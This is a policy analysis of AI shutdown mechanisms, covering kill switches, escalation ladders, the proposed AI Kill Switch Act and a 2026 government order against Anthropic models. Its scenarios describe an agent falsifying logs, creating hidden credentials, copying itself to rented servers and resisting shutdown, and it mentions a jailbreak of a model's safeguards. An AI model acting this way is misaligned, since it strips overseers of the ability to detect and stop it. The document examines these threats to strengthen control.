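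Some products can already shut down AI agents on a small scale. MuleSoft, a company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It blocks the credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, that an agent needs to do its work. This is a good design for an ordinary malfunction, because the agent can't do much without access to other systems. It will not stop an agent that has obtained credentials the company doesn't know about.

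Chip-level switches are mostly still proposals. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists them alongside limits on how fast chips can exchange data. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. Such a chip would stop unless its licence was renewed, so an authority could shut it down without finding it first. But if each licence lasted 30 days, a chip could keep running for up to 30 days after the authority decided not to renew its licence. Shorter licences would reduce this delay, but a fault in the licensing system would then stop harmless work sooner too.

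Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objects that building kill switches into American chips would make the chips more expensive and raise fears that the US government could shut down customers' computing. Those fears would give buyers a reason to choose foreign chips without the switch, and chips already sold would also lack it.

Feldgoise and colleagues say that before anyone uses a switch, people need to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them. They also need a way to check that the measure worked. For example, an engineer who revokes an agent's credentials should be able to confirm that its activity has stopped by checking records the agent cannot alter.

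### The six steps in the Brown report

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, gives the most detailed account of how these measures might fail one after another. It lists the possible responses to an out-of-control system in order of escalation, with cutting grid power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

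| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
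| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough to keep it online, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut grid power | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

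Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware, so step 3 is unavailable.

Step 1 fails from the beginning because the agent gives the firm falsified logs. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including electricity companies and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It adapts faster than the defenders. It also creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, and step 2 fails too because nobody has a full list of them.

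The data-centre operator could still switch off the machines, but if it refuses, the authorities need a court order. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports that getting one could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up about 800 gigabytes and could be copied in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The copy would need roughly 16 H100 chips to run comfortably. Renting them would cost about $1,050 a day at October 2026 prices, which an agent that had extorted money from hospitals could afford.

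Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They think it would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware the authorities have identified. In a civilisational emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

The steps of the ladder can fail together, which makes it less safe than it looks. Suppose each of the first five steps has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all five would fail in only one case in 100,000. But if the agent deceives everyone who would have to act in one case in 50, all five fail in at least one case in 50, however many steps there are. Colgan and colleagues argue that an adversarial system would try to cause all the failures at once, by deceiving or coercing people or by compromising the computers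 that carry out the order. HSE asks engineers to guard against such shared causes by using different technology and separate power supplies for different protections.

Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that some models have resisted shutdown in tests. A shutdown switch should therefore not depend on the model's cooperation or run on computers the model can control.

### Why cutting grid power is a weak last resort

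Data centres have batteries and generators to keep serving customers during a power cut, and these work just as well when the cut is deliberate. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, reports three large events in which data centres disconnected themselves from the grid. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a power line in northern Virginia out of service, and data centres using about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power in two waves. Events in July 2024 and February 2025 each involved about 1,500 megawatts. *Incident Review Large Load Loss*, by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, attributes the 2024 disconnection to the customers rather than the grid operator. Power Magazine reports that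 about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours in that event because some data centres' equipment counts voltage disturbances and, after about three in a minute, keeps the site on backup power until someone manually reconnects it.

Backup power can keep a data centre running for a day. In July 2026, a small off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel generators while its gas turbines were out of action for 24 hours, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Axios also reports that 12 planned projects, with a combined capacity of about 10,600 megawatts, would use on-site power as their main supply, so cutting their grid connection would do little to stop them.

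To be sure the chips have stopped, someone must therefore turn off the batteries and generators too, either with the operator's help or by entering the site by force. A willing operator can shut down the machines itself, which is step 4 of the ladder, so cutting grid power helps mainly when the operator refuses and its fuel runs out before the harm is done.

The effect on the grid is a smaller obstacle. When a large user suddenly disconnects, voltage and frequency rise, which can damage equipment. In the July 2026 event, PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, without significant effects on reliability. A planned cut to one site should be easier to handle, because operators could reduce generation beforehand.

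Finding the right building may be the hardest part. In the earlier example, training a model of 400 billion parameters took 10,000 H100s more than three months, but two ordinary servers with eight chips each can run it. Even at 10% of their peak speed, those 16 chips could produce about 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 20 copies of the model to write 100 tokens a second each. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites able to run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to train it. Inspectors would have the same difficulty finding these sites as they would finding hidden groups of 16 chips under the proposed treaty on training runs.

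A commercial service may run in many data centres and automatically send requests to another when one goes down. An authority that cut power to a single building might only slow the service.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can stop a model on its own servers within minutes, but it has less control over copies hosted elsewhere. If a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may need that company's help. If a customer runs a licensed copy on its own machines, the developer may have only a contract to rely on, as in the Brown scenario.

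Developers can avoid much of this problem with licensed models by letting customers train a version further on the developer's servers, without handing over its parameters. The developer can then still shut it down. Some customers, such as hospitals with confidential records or armed forces with secret ones, will insist on using their own machines. A contract could require these customers to maintain a tested shutdown procedure and give the developer a contact who answers at any hour. This would help only if the customer knows what its system is doing and is honest about it.

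A developer cannot shut down an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it. The developer can take down the original file and withdraw the licence, but neither deletes the copies on other people's disks. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it when asked, 100 people still have copies that can spread. Those who keep their copies are also more likely than those who delete them to want the model for something harmful.

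Modified versions are even harder to find because further training changes the parameters, so a search for exact copies of the original file will not detect them. Open models are difficult to monitor because people can use and change them with little oversight, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

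Authorities can still limit the harm from a model after its parameters are published, but they cannot recall it. Large cloud companies could stop hosting the model, which would deprive most people of a convenient way to run it. Network companies could block a service that criminals had built on it, and software suppliers could repair the flaws it exploits. Because the decision to publish is effectively the last chance to keep such a model out of use, the tests before an open release have to be more demanding than those for a service that its developer can switch off.

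### The cost of stopping, and partial measures

Stopping a widely used model also stops everything that depends on it. A software company may be able to wait a day, but a hospital that uses the model to sort incoming patients may have too few staff to do the work by hand. The problem is real, since two Anthropic models went out of service in June 2026. Customers can arrange a second supplier, but it may not have enough chips if thousands switch at once.

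For this reason, a useful shutdown mechanism includes options other than turning the whole system off. A company can *throttle* a service by limiting how many requests it accepts or how fast it answers. It can disable one function, such as running code or sending emails, and leave ordinary conversation available. It can suspend one group of customers. It can also *roll back* to an earlier version, which keeps the service available if that version doesn't have the fault. A rollback is quick only if the developer has kept the old version ready to run, and it does not undo what the newer version has already done.

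The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require certain powerful systems to support throttling, suspension and full shutdown. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* says the bill's $500 million revenue threshold would probably limit it to major developers and companies that build systems on their models. The article advises companies that buy AI services to consider such shutdown measures in their contracts before any law requires them.

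Partial measures let a company act on weaker evidence. Suppose a suspected incident would do $500 million of harm if it is real. A full shutdown would prevent all of the harm and cost customers $50 million. Throttling would prevent half and cost them $5 million. The table shows which choice has the lowest expected cost.

| Probability that the incident is real | With only an on/off switch | With throttling available |
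|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 2–10% | Do nothing | Throttle |
| 10–18% | Shut down | Throttle |
| Above 18% | Shut down | Shut down |

With only an on/off switch, the company should wait until the probability reaches 10% before shutting down. If it can throttle the service, it should start doing so at 2% and investigate, holding off a full shutdown until 18%. These figures are invented, and the comparison fits cases such as criminals using a service to write thousands of fraudulent messages, where halving the number of messages roughly halves the harm. Throttling would only delay the escape of an agent that is copying itself to other machines, so the comparison doesn't apply there, and cutting the agent's network access first makes more sense than slowing it down.

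### Detection, escalation and drills

Every measure so far depends on someone noticing the problem and warning a person who can act. Somani and colleagues found gaps at both stages. Detection relies mainly on tests before release and monitoring by the developers themselves, with little independent checking. Governments and companies do not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, which warning signs are best, or when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

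The report recommends a shared definition of loss of control and common criteria for detecting it. It also asks governments to consider mandatory incident reporting and to set up protected channels for employees to raise an alarm. Those channels could matter a great deal when a developer sees the problem but has a commercial reason to keep its service running.

Graded warning levels can help if people act on the lower ones. At level 5, the highest on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, controls have broken down, corrective measures do not work and few options remain for containing the system. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant resources before anyone detects the risk. They add that ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential but may not be enough.

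Each person added to the chain is another person who can fail. Suppose an engineer on night duty must recognise an alarm, a manager must confirm it, and an executive must authorise the shutdown. If each of them fails one time in ten, which is HSE's typical rate, the chain fails 27% of the time. At HSE's best rate of one in 100, it fails 3% of the time. HSE associates the better rate with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. For alarms that matter to safety, it calls for a written procedure that is simple, obvious and always the same. An AI company can also shorten the chain by letting the night engineer throttle the service or disconnect one agent without asking anyone.

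Somani and colleagues want developers to define their escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Governments have begun with discussion exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members facing a crisis in which criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. RAND had earlier run an American exercise four times, with participants acting as the president's senior national security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

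Such exercises can show officials that they don't know whom to call or what information they need, but not whether a credential stops working or whether a service moves to another data centre when the first one closes. To test those things, a developer has to disconnect real machines, starting with a small group that customers will not miss, and time how long all activity takes to end. The drill should include the cloud companies and data-centre operators who would have to act in an emergency, and some of it should happen at night. It should finish with a check that staff have left every switch in working order, because at Buncefield routine tests left the switch disabled.

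## Deciding who may order a shutdown, and when

A company may be reluctant to shut down its own system because it would lose money and customers, while a government with the power to order a shutdown may act too late, on poor evidence or for political reasons. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that American lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified.

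### What a shutdown law has to settle

The developer knows the system best and can shut it down within minutes, but loses revenue by doing so. A government agency has no revenue at stake, but it depends on the developer for much of its evidence, and its head is usually a political appointee. A judge is the most independent of the three and normally the slowest. Customers can also have a say in shutting down the systems they use, and TechTarget reports that some companies already ask for this in their contracts.

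A law must also specify how sure the decision-maker must be. In the earlier example with only an on/off switch, shutting down was worthwhile once the probability of a real incident reached 10%. If officials had to show that an incident was more likely than not, they couldn't order a worthwhile shutdown when the probability was between 10% and 50%. The evidence required should increase with the length and severity of the order. A low standard of proof is easier to justify for six hours of throttling, which is much less disruptive than a month offline.

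The order must also go to someone who can carry it out. In the Brown University scenario, the developer had no control over its customer's copy, so an order to the developer would have achieved nothing.

### Which companies the House bill covers

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

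The bill has a cost test and a revenue test, and a company must meet both. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At the October 2026 rental price, $100 million buys about 5.3 × 10^25 operations. The company must also operate the system or a product that incorporates it, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The table applies both tests to invented cases.

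| Case | Cost of computing | Revenue from the system last year | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | $190 million | $5 billion | Yes |
| New company with an identical model | $190 million | $50 million | No |
| Established developer with a smaller model | $72 million | $5 billion | No |
| Developer using an unreleased model internally | $190 million | None | No |

The revenue test may have an unintended gap. It counts revenue from "such technology". If that phrase means the particular system, a new flagship model would have no revenue from the previous year, and the law would not cover it when people know least about it. Congress could close the gap by counting revenue from all of a company's large models.

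The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account what the systems can do and the burden on small businesses. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks. A later rule could bring in the new company, or exclude one that Congress meant to cover.

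A covered company would have to be able to stop running the system, cut off users' access and shut the system down completely. It would also have to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use that it or the Secretary considered risky. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring throttling, the disabling of single functions, or a switch to an earlier version, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the act as establishing a graduated response framework.

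### Which events allow an order

The Secretary could give an emergency order after determining that one of four events had occurred outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
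- the system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second event requires harm. The fourth, read literally, covers a shopping assistant that keeps signing customers up for a newsletter against its operator's instructions. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so a court should strike down a full shutdown in that case. But that requirement would be the only protection against overreaction to a trivial fault.

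The list is also too narrow because it covers only events that have already happened. Evidence that a system will probably kill people tomorrow does not permit an order today, unless the system has already hidden something, resisted shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. Misuse is even harder to fit into the list. If a criminal gets a model to write an attack program, the model may be pursuing the criminal's goal, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that counts as loss of control.

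The bill probably does not cover the attack on Hugging Face, although Lieu's office says that it addresses the attack. Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The government could argue that the agents had left the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and the argument would not bring an unreleased model under the bill.

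### Appeals and fines

Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither would have to agree. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's parameters and activity records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a report explaining the decision.

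The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives the court no deadline, sets no expiry date for the order, and gives customers no appeal of their own.

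Most violations would carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, while defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $13.7 million a day, so it would lose more by continuing than by stopping. A company with $50 billion takes in $137 million a day, and the fine would take about 15% of that. The Attorney General could also ask a court to force the company to comply, which would probably matter more to the largest developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for the larger company, equal to 75 days of the American fine for defying an emergency order.

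### Proposals that give the power to someone else

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that an open-ended requirement would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into drug-prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported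 in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of the main AI bills to advance.

Paul's objection is weaker against the House bill, whose two tests exclude a small medical software company. But if that company's product runs on a covered model, an order against the model also stops the product. Kennedy's version reduces the risk of political misuse by leaving officials out, but it does little about a company that sees the danger and keeps selling.

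California does not yet have a shutdown power. The state's November report recommended one, but the legislature would normally have to create it, because executive orders such as Governor Newsom's N-9-26 mainly direct state agencies. Congress could still override a state law. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu accepts that federal rules may replace weaker state ones but would reject a bill that prevented states from going further.

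Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a company that refuses. Unlike the American Secretary, the Commission does not have to wait for an incident. It can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article sets a looser condition for withdrawal, even though that is a harsher measure, and requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate".

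The Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, but it can act sooner in urgent cases. It may also begin with a structured dialogue and make the company's promises binding. This procedure suits a model with weak safeguards better than an agent that is breaking into hospital networks. The order would also apply only to the EU market.

### The order of 12 June 2026

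The nearest thing to a government shutdown of a leading AI model happened without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it took both models offline for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026). Access returned from 1 July.

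American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a transatlantic think tank. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system of reviews and ruled out mandatory licences, a critic wrote in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Officials also tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

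The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical information as well as goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

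It is uncertain whether the rules stretch that far. They fit a model's parameters best, because those are technology that someone can copy and send abroad. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive its parameters. The government could argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled information. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the answers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was inadequate. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that the rules are written for the transfer of an identifiable item from one party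 to another, whereas anyone can use an online model at any time.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards and obtain help with a working cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew about those flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

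An independent tester could have settled much of this by giving the same requests to both companies' models. If GPT-5.5 had done equally well, removing Fable would have left an attacker no worse off. But the directive was still unpublished when ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* appeared, and without public evidence it was almost impossible for outsiders to judge who was right.

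### What the order cost

Businesses and security defenders lost a tool that some businesses had built their work around. R Street, a free-market think tank, reports in *The Fable Fiasco* that a security researcher who reviewed the findings said the testers had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI". Rozenshtein warns that a ban covering foreign employees could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

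The order restricted access by nationality, which was a poor guide to danger. As written, it barred a French engineer repairing hospital software from using the model, but not an American criminal. A better-targeted order could have suspended suspicious accounts or blocked help with exploiting software flaws until Anthropic had repaired its filters.

Critics also suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which was fighting that decision in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' similarly capable models. None of this proves that officials invented the danger, and the reported requests to pause or fix the model suggest that at least some took it seriously. But the government had published no standard for such orders,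 so no one could check whether it was treating Anthropic like its rivals.

The case shows that an order can work within hours when a company runs a closed model on servers it controls and chooses to obey. It is much weaker evidence about open-weight models or about a system that resists.

### Whether the House bill would have done better

Lieu argues that the June order proves the need for his bill, because officials had to improvise with a trade rule that left them no option between doing nothing and ordering a worldwide shutdown. The table compares the order with the House bill and the European power.

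| | June export order | House bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | European Commission |
| Grounds | National security, with no published standard | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Measures | Ban on foreign nationals' access | Any proportionate step, up to full shutdown | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU |
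| Expiry date | None made public | None | None in Article 93 |
| Company's recourse | Mainly negotiation, since Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court | A hearing first, except in urgent cases, then the EU's courts |

The bill would improve the procedure considerably. The company could challenge the decision, Congress would learn the reasons for it, and officials would have milder measures to choose from.

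But the bill might not have applied in June. A tester had demonstrated a jailbreak, which is not clearly one of the four incidents, and Fable 5 had probably earned nothing in 2025. The bill would also leave the export-control power unchanged, so a government that could not meet the new conditions could send another letter under it. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to restrict that use of export law or require the same safeguards for it.

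### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose the bill is in force and covers a company whose AI agent runs code for 40,000 businesses. The agent brought in $5 billion last year. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, while tidying one customer's billing system, it starts using stolen passwords to enter other companies' systems, at a rate of about 20 systems an hour, and deleting the evidence from its activity logs.

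| Time | What happens | What the bill provides |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The agent hides its actions from the monitoring system | This is already a covered incident, whatever the damage |
| Hour 3 | A night engineer finds a mismatch in the logs and suspends one customer's account | The company must be able to do this; it now has 15 days to report |
| Hour 6 | A bank notices an intruder and calls CISA | CISA can investigate and demand documents |
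| Hour 12 | CISA concludes that the agent is responsible | The Secretary consults the two other officials |
| Hour 16 | The Secretary orders the company to stop the agent running code for anyone, but leaves its chat service on | The order must be proportionate |
| Hour 18 | The company complies and notifies its customers | It must preserve the records and confirm compliance, and CISA must check |
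| Hour 64 | The deadline for asking the Secretary to reconsider passes | The order stays in force throughout |
| Day 15 | The company's incident report is due | – |
| Day 60 | The deadline for going to court arrives | The order has no expiry date |

By hour 18 the agent has entered about 360 systems. If the engineer had turned off code execution for every customer at hour 3, it would have entered about 60. The company's ability and willingness to act alone therefore matter more here than the Secretary's power. A much shorter reporting deadline would also help, since CISA learned of the incident from a bank and a 15-day deadline is nearly useless in an emergency. A sensible rule would require a telephone call within an hour or two and a full report later.

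Now suppose the alarm was false, and the Secretary had ordered a full shutdown. At hour 30 the company shows that a customer's maintenance program deleted the log entries, and asks the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has until hour 150 to answer. If the Secretary takes all of that time, the service will have been offline for five and a half days and the company will have lost about $75 million in revenue. Its customers would also have losses, and the bill compensates neither the company nor its customers.

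### Vague triggers and political misuse

Congress could reduce the danger of trivial or mistaken orders by tightening the triggers. For example, it could limit the definition of loss of control to cases where a system gains access to other people's computers, copies its own parameters without permission, or threatens a critical service. Before passing the definition, Congress should test it on past incidents and harmless faults, and revise it if it includes the newsletter but leaves out the attack on Hugging Face.

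Political misuse is harder to prevent through the bill's wording. The Secretary must consult two officials, but all three work for the president, so this is a weak check on a president who wants to punish a company. The bill also requires a report to Congress, which helps, but it sets no deadline. It exempts the information companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so the public might see little of the evidence.

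Amodei proposed a stronger safeguard two days before his company received the letter. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model if the testers found it unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. If officials had to publish the testers' findings and apply the same test to comparable models, they would find it much harder to single out one company. In a fast-moving emergency, the testing would have to come after the order, which is another reason to keep the first order short.

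### Due process and free speech

American constitutional law may also limit shutdown orders. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its parameters, and that it protects the text a model writes, which they treat as the product of a tool. They would consider a government restriction on releasing an open model, or on access to a hosted one, a *prior restraint*, an order that blocks speech in advance and that American courts rarely allow. They also think the authority for such restrictions must come from Congress, which is a reason to prefer a statute to an improvised letter. Scher is not an opponent of strong rules, having also co-written the proposed treaty on training runs.

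In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to go to court promptly and prove that it could ban a film. Any ban before the court's decision had to be brief. Under the House bill, by contrast, the order continues indefinitely and the company has to sue. A court might accept this when an agent is breaking into computers, because the order would target conduct rather than speech. In 1908 the Court allowed officials to destroy spoiled food without a hearing, as long as the owner could sue afterwards. An order against a chatbot because of what it might tell people would be harder to defend.

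A time limit would address much of this objection. Congress could make every order lapse after 72 hours unless the Secretary persuaded a judge to extend it. In the false alarm above, the order would have expired at hour 88 at the latest, and the company would have lost about $40 million instead of $75 million. To extend an order in a real emergency, the government would need lawyers and technical witnesses who could prepare a case over a weekend.

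### Companies that hide incidents

A company that reports an incident gives the government grounds to shut it down. Suppose the company in the example thinks reporting brings a 20% chance of a seven-day shutdown. The expected loss is 0.2 × 7 × $13.7 million, or about $19 million. If it stays silent for 30 days after the report is due, the fine is at most $60 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most $12 million, so silence is cheaper. Reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above 32%.

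This leaves out lawsuits, lost reputation and the further harm a hidden fault may cause, all of which favour reporting. The Secretary would also have to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. But the incentive is still badly designed, especially for larger companies, which lose more in a shutdown but face the same maximum fine. Congress could link the fine to revenue, protect employees who report incidents, and promise companies that report within hours the mildest measure that could contain the problem.

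Companies may also avoid looking for incidents, since the 15 days begin only when they become aware of one. Requiring companies to monitor for incidents would address this better than raising the fine.

### A switch that someone else could use

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with an AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its human controllers. An order to the company would then come too late, but an independent switch that the company had built and tested beforehand might still work.

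A mandatory switch also gives attackers a new target. Someone who stole the credentials for it could turn off a service that thousands of hospitals and banks use. The House bill does not specifically require protecting the switch against intruders, and the shutdown standards CISA would publish are voluntary. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would make stolen credentials less dangerous, but it would also add a person whose failure could block the shutdown.

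### Dependence on another country's decision

In June, a decision in Washington cut off a service to customers around the world who had no say in it. Two days later, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) argued from India that countries now had to build their own AI. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis) replies that the order may have reflected a legitimate concern about cyberattacks, and that Europeans should not regard it as a deliberate kill switch against them. Christakis is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost access too. But losing software for 18 days harms a hospital whatever the motive.

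The House bill would require companies to notify all users, including those abroad, but only after the order was given. A better rule would require officials to consider essential services abroad before deciding and, if the danger allowed, to give those services time to move to an earlier version or another supplier. Allied governments could also agree in advance on whom to call.

Building a domestic alternative takes years and may produce a weaker model, so a second supplier in another country is the more realistic protection for most hospitals and companies. A second supplier does not help a government that wants to stop a dangerous foreign system. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The objection in the title is that superintelligent systems built in the United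 States would overwhelm Britain anyway. A British order could disconnect British customers from such a system, but only American officials or the company itself could readily switch it off.

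## Checking the instruments against harms that have occurred

Cases of real harm are a way to test the assumptions about danger behind compute thresholds, capability caps and emergency shutdowns. The six cases below range from a government's scoring program to a frontier model that its developer never released. For each, the table shows whether the system would have crossed the European compute threshold of 10^25 operations or the Californian one of 10^26, whether a legislator could plausibly have written a cap beforehand that would have caught it, and whether switching it off once someone had evidence of a problem would have limited the harm.

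| Case | Above a compute threshold? | Caught by a capability cap? | Limited by a shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits, from 2013 | No | No | Partly, if officials had recognised the harm |
| ChatGPT and the death of Adam Raine, 2025 | Europe's, but not California's | Probably not | Possibly, by interrupting one conversation |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, 2025–26 | The chatbot very probably; the image generator unknown | Yes, if the cap required working safeguards | Yes |
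| Strike on a school in Minab, 2026 | Very probably, if Claude was involved | Probably not | No |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | Very probably both | Only if it applied before testing | Yes |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 2026 | Unknown | No | No |

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so most answers in the second column are inferences. A threshold also helps only if the duties it triggers address the harm.

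### Dutch families treated as fraudsters

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a program that gave applications for childcare benefit a risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as a self-learning model that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. An official checked each application with a high score but received no explanation of the score. The authority stopped payments to many parents and demanded back whole years of benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over small errors. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

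The program was tiny. Even if it learned from a million applications with 100 details each, and went through them 1,000 times at six operations per detail, training would have taken 6 × 10^11 operations. A single H100 chip at 40% utilisation performs that many in less than two milliseconds. The European threshold is about 17 trillion times higher.

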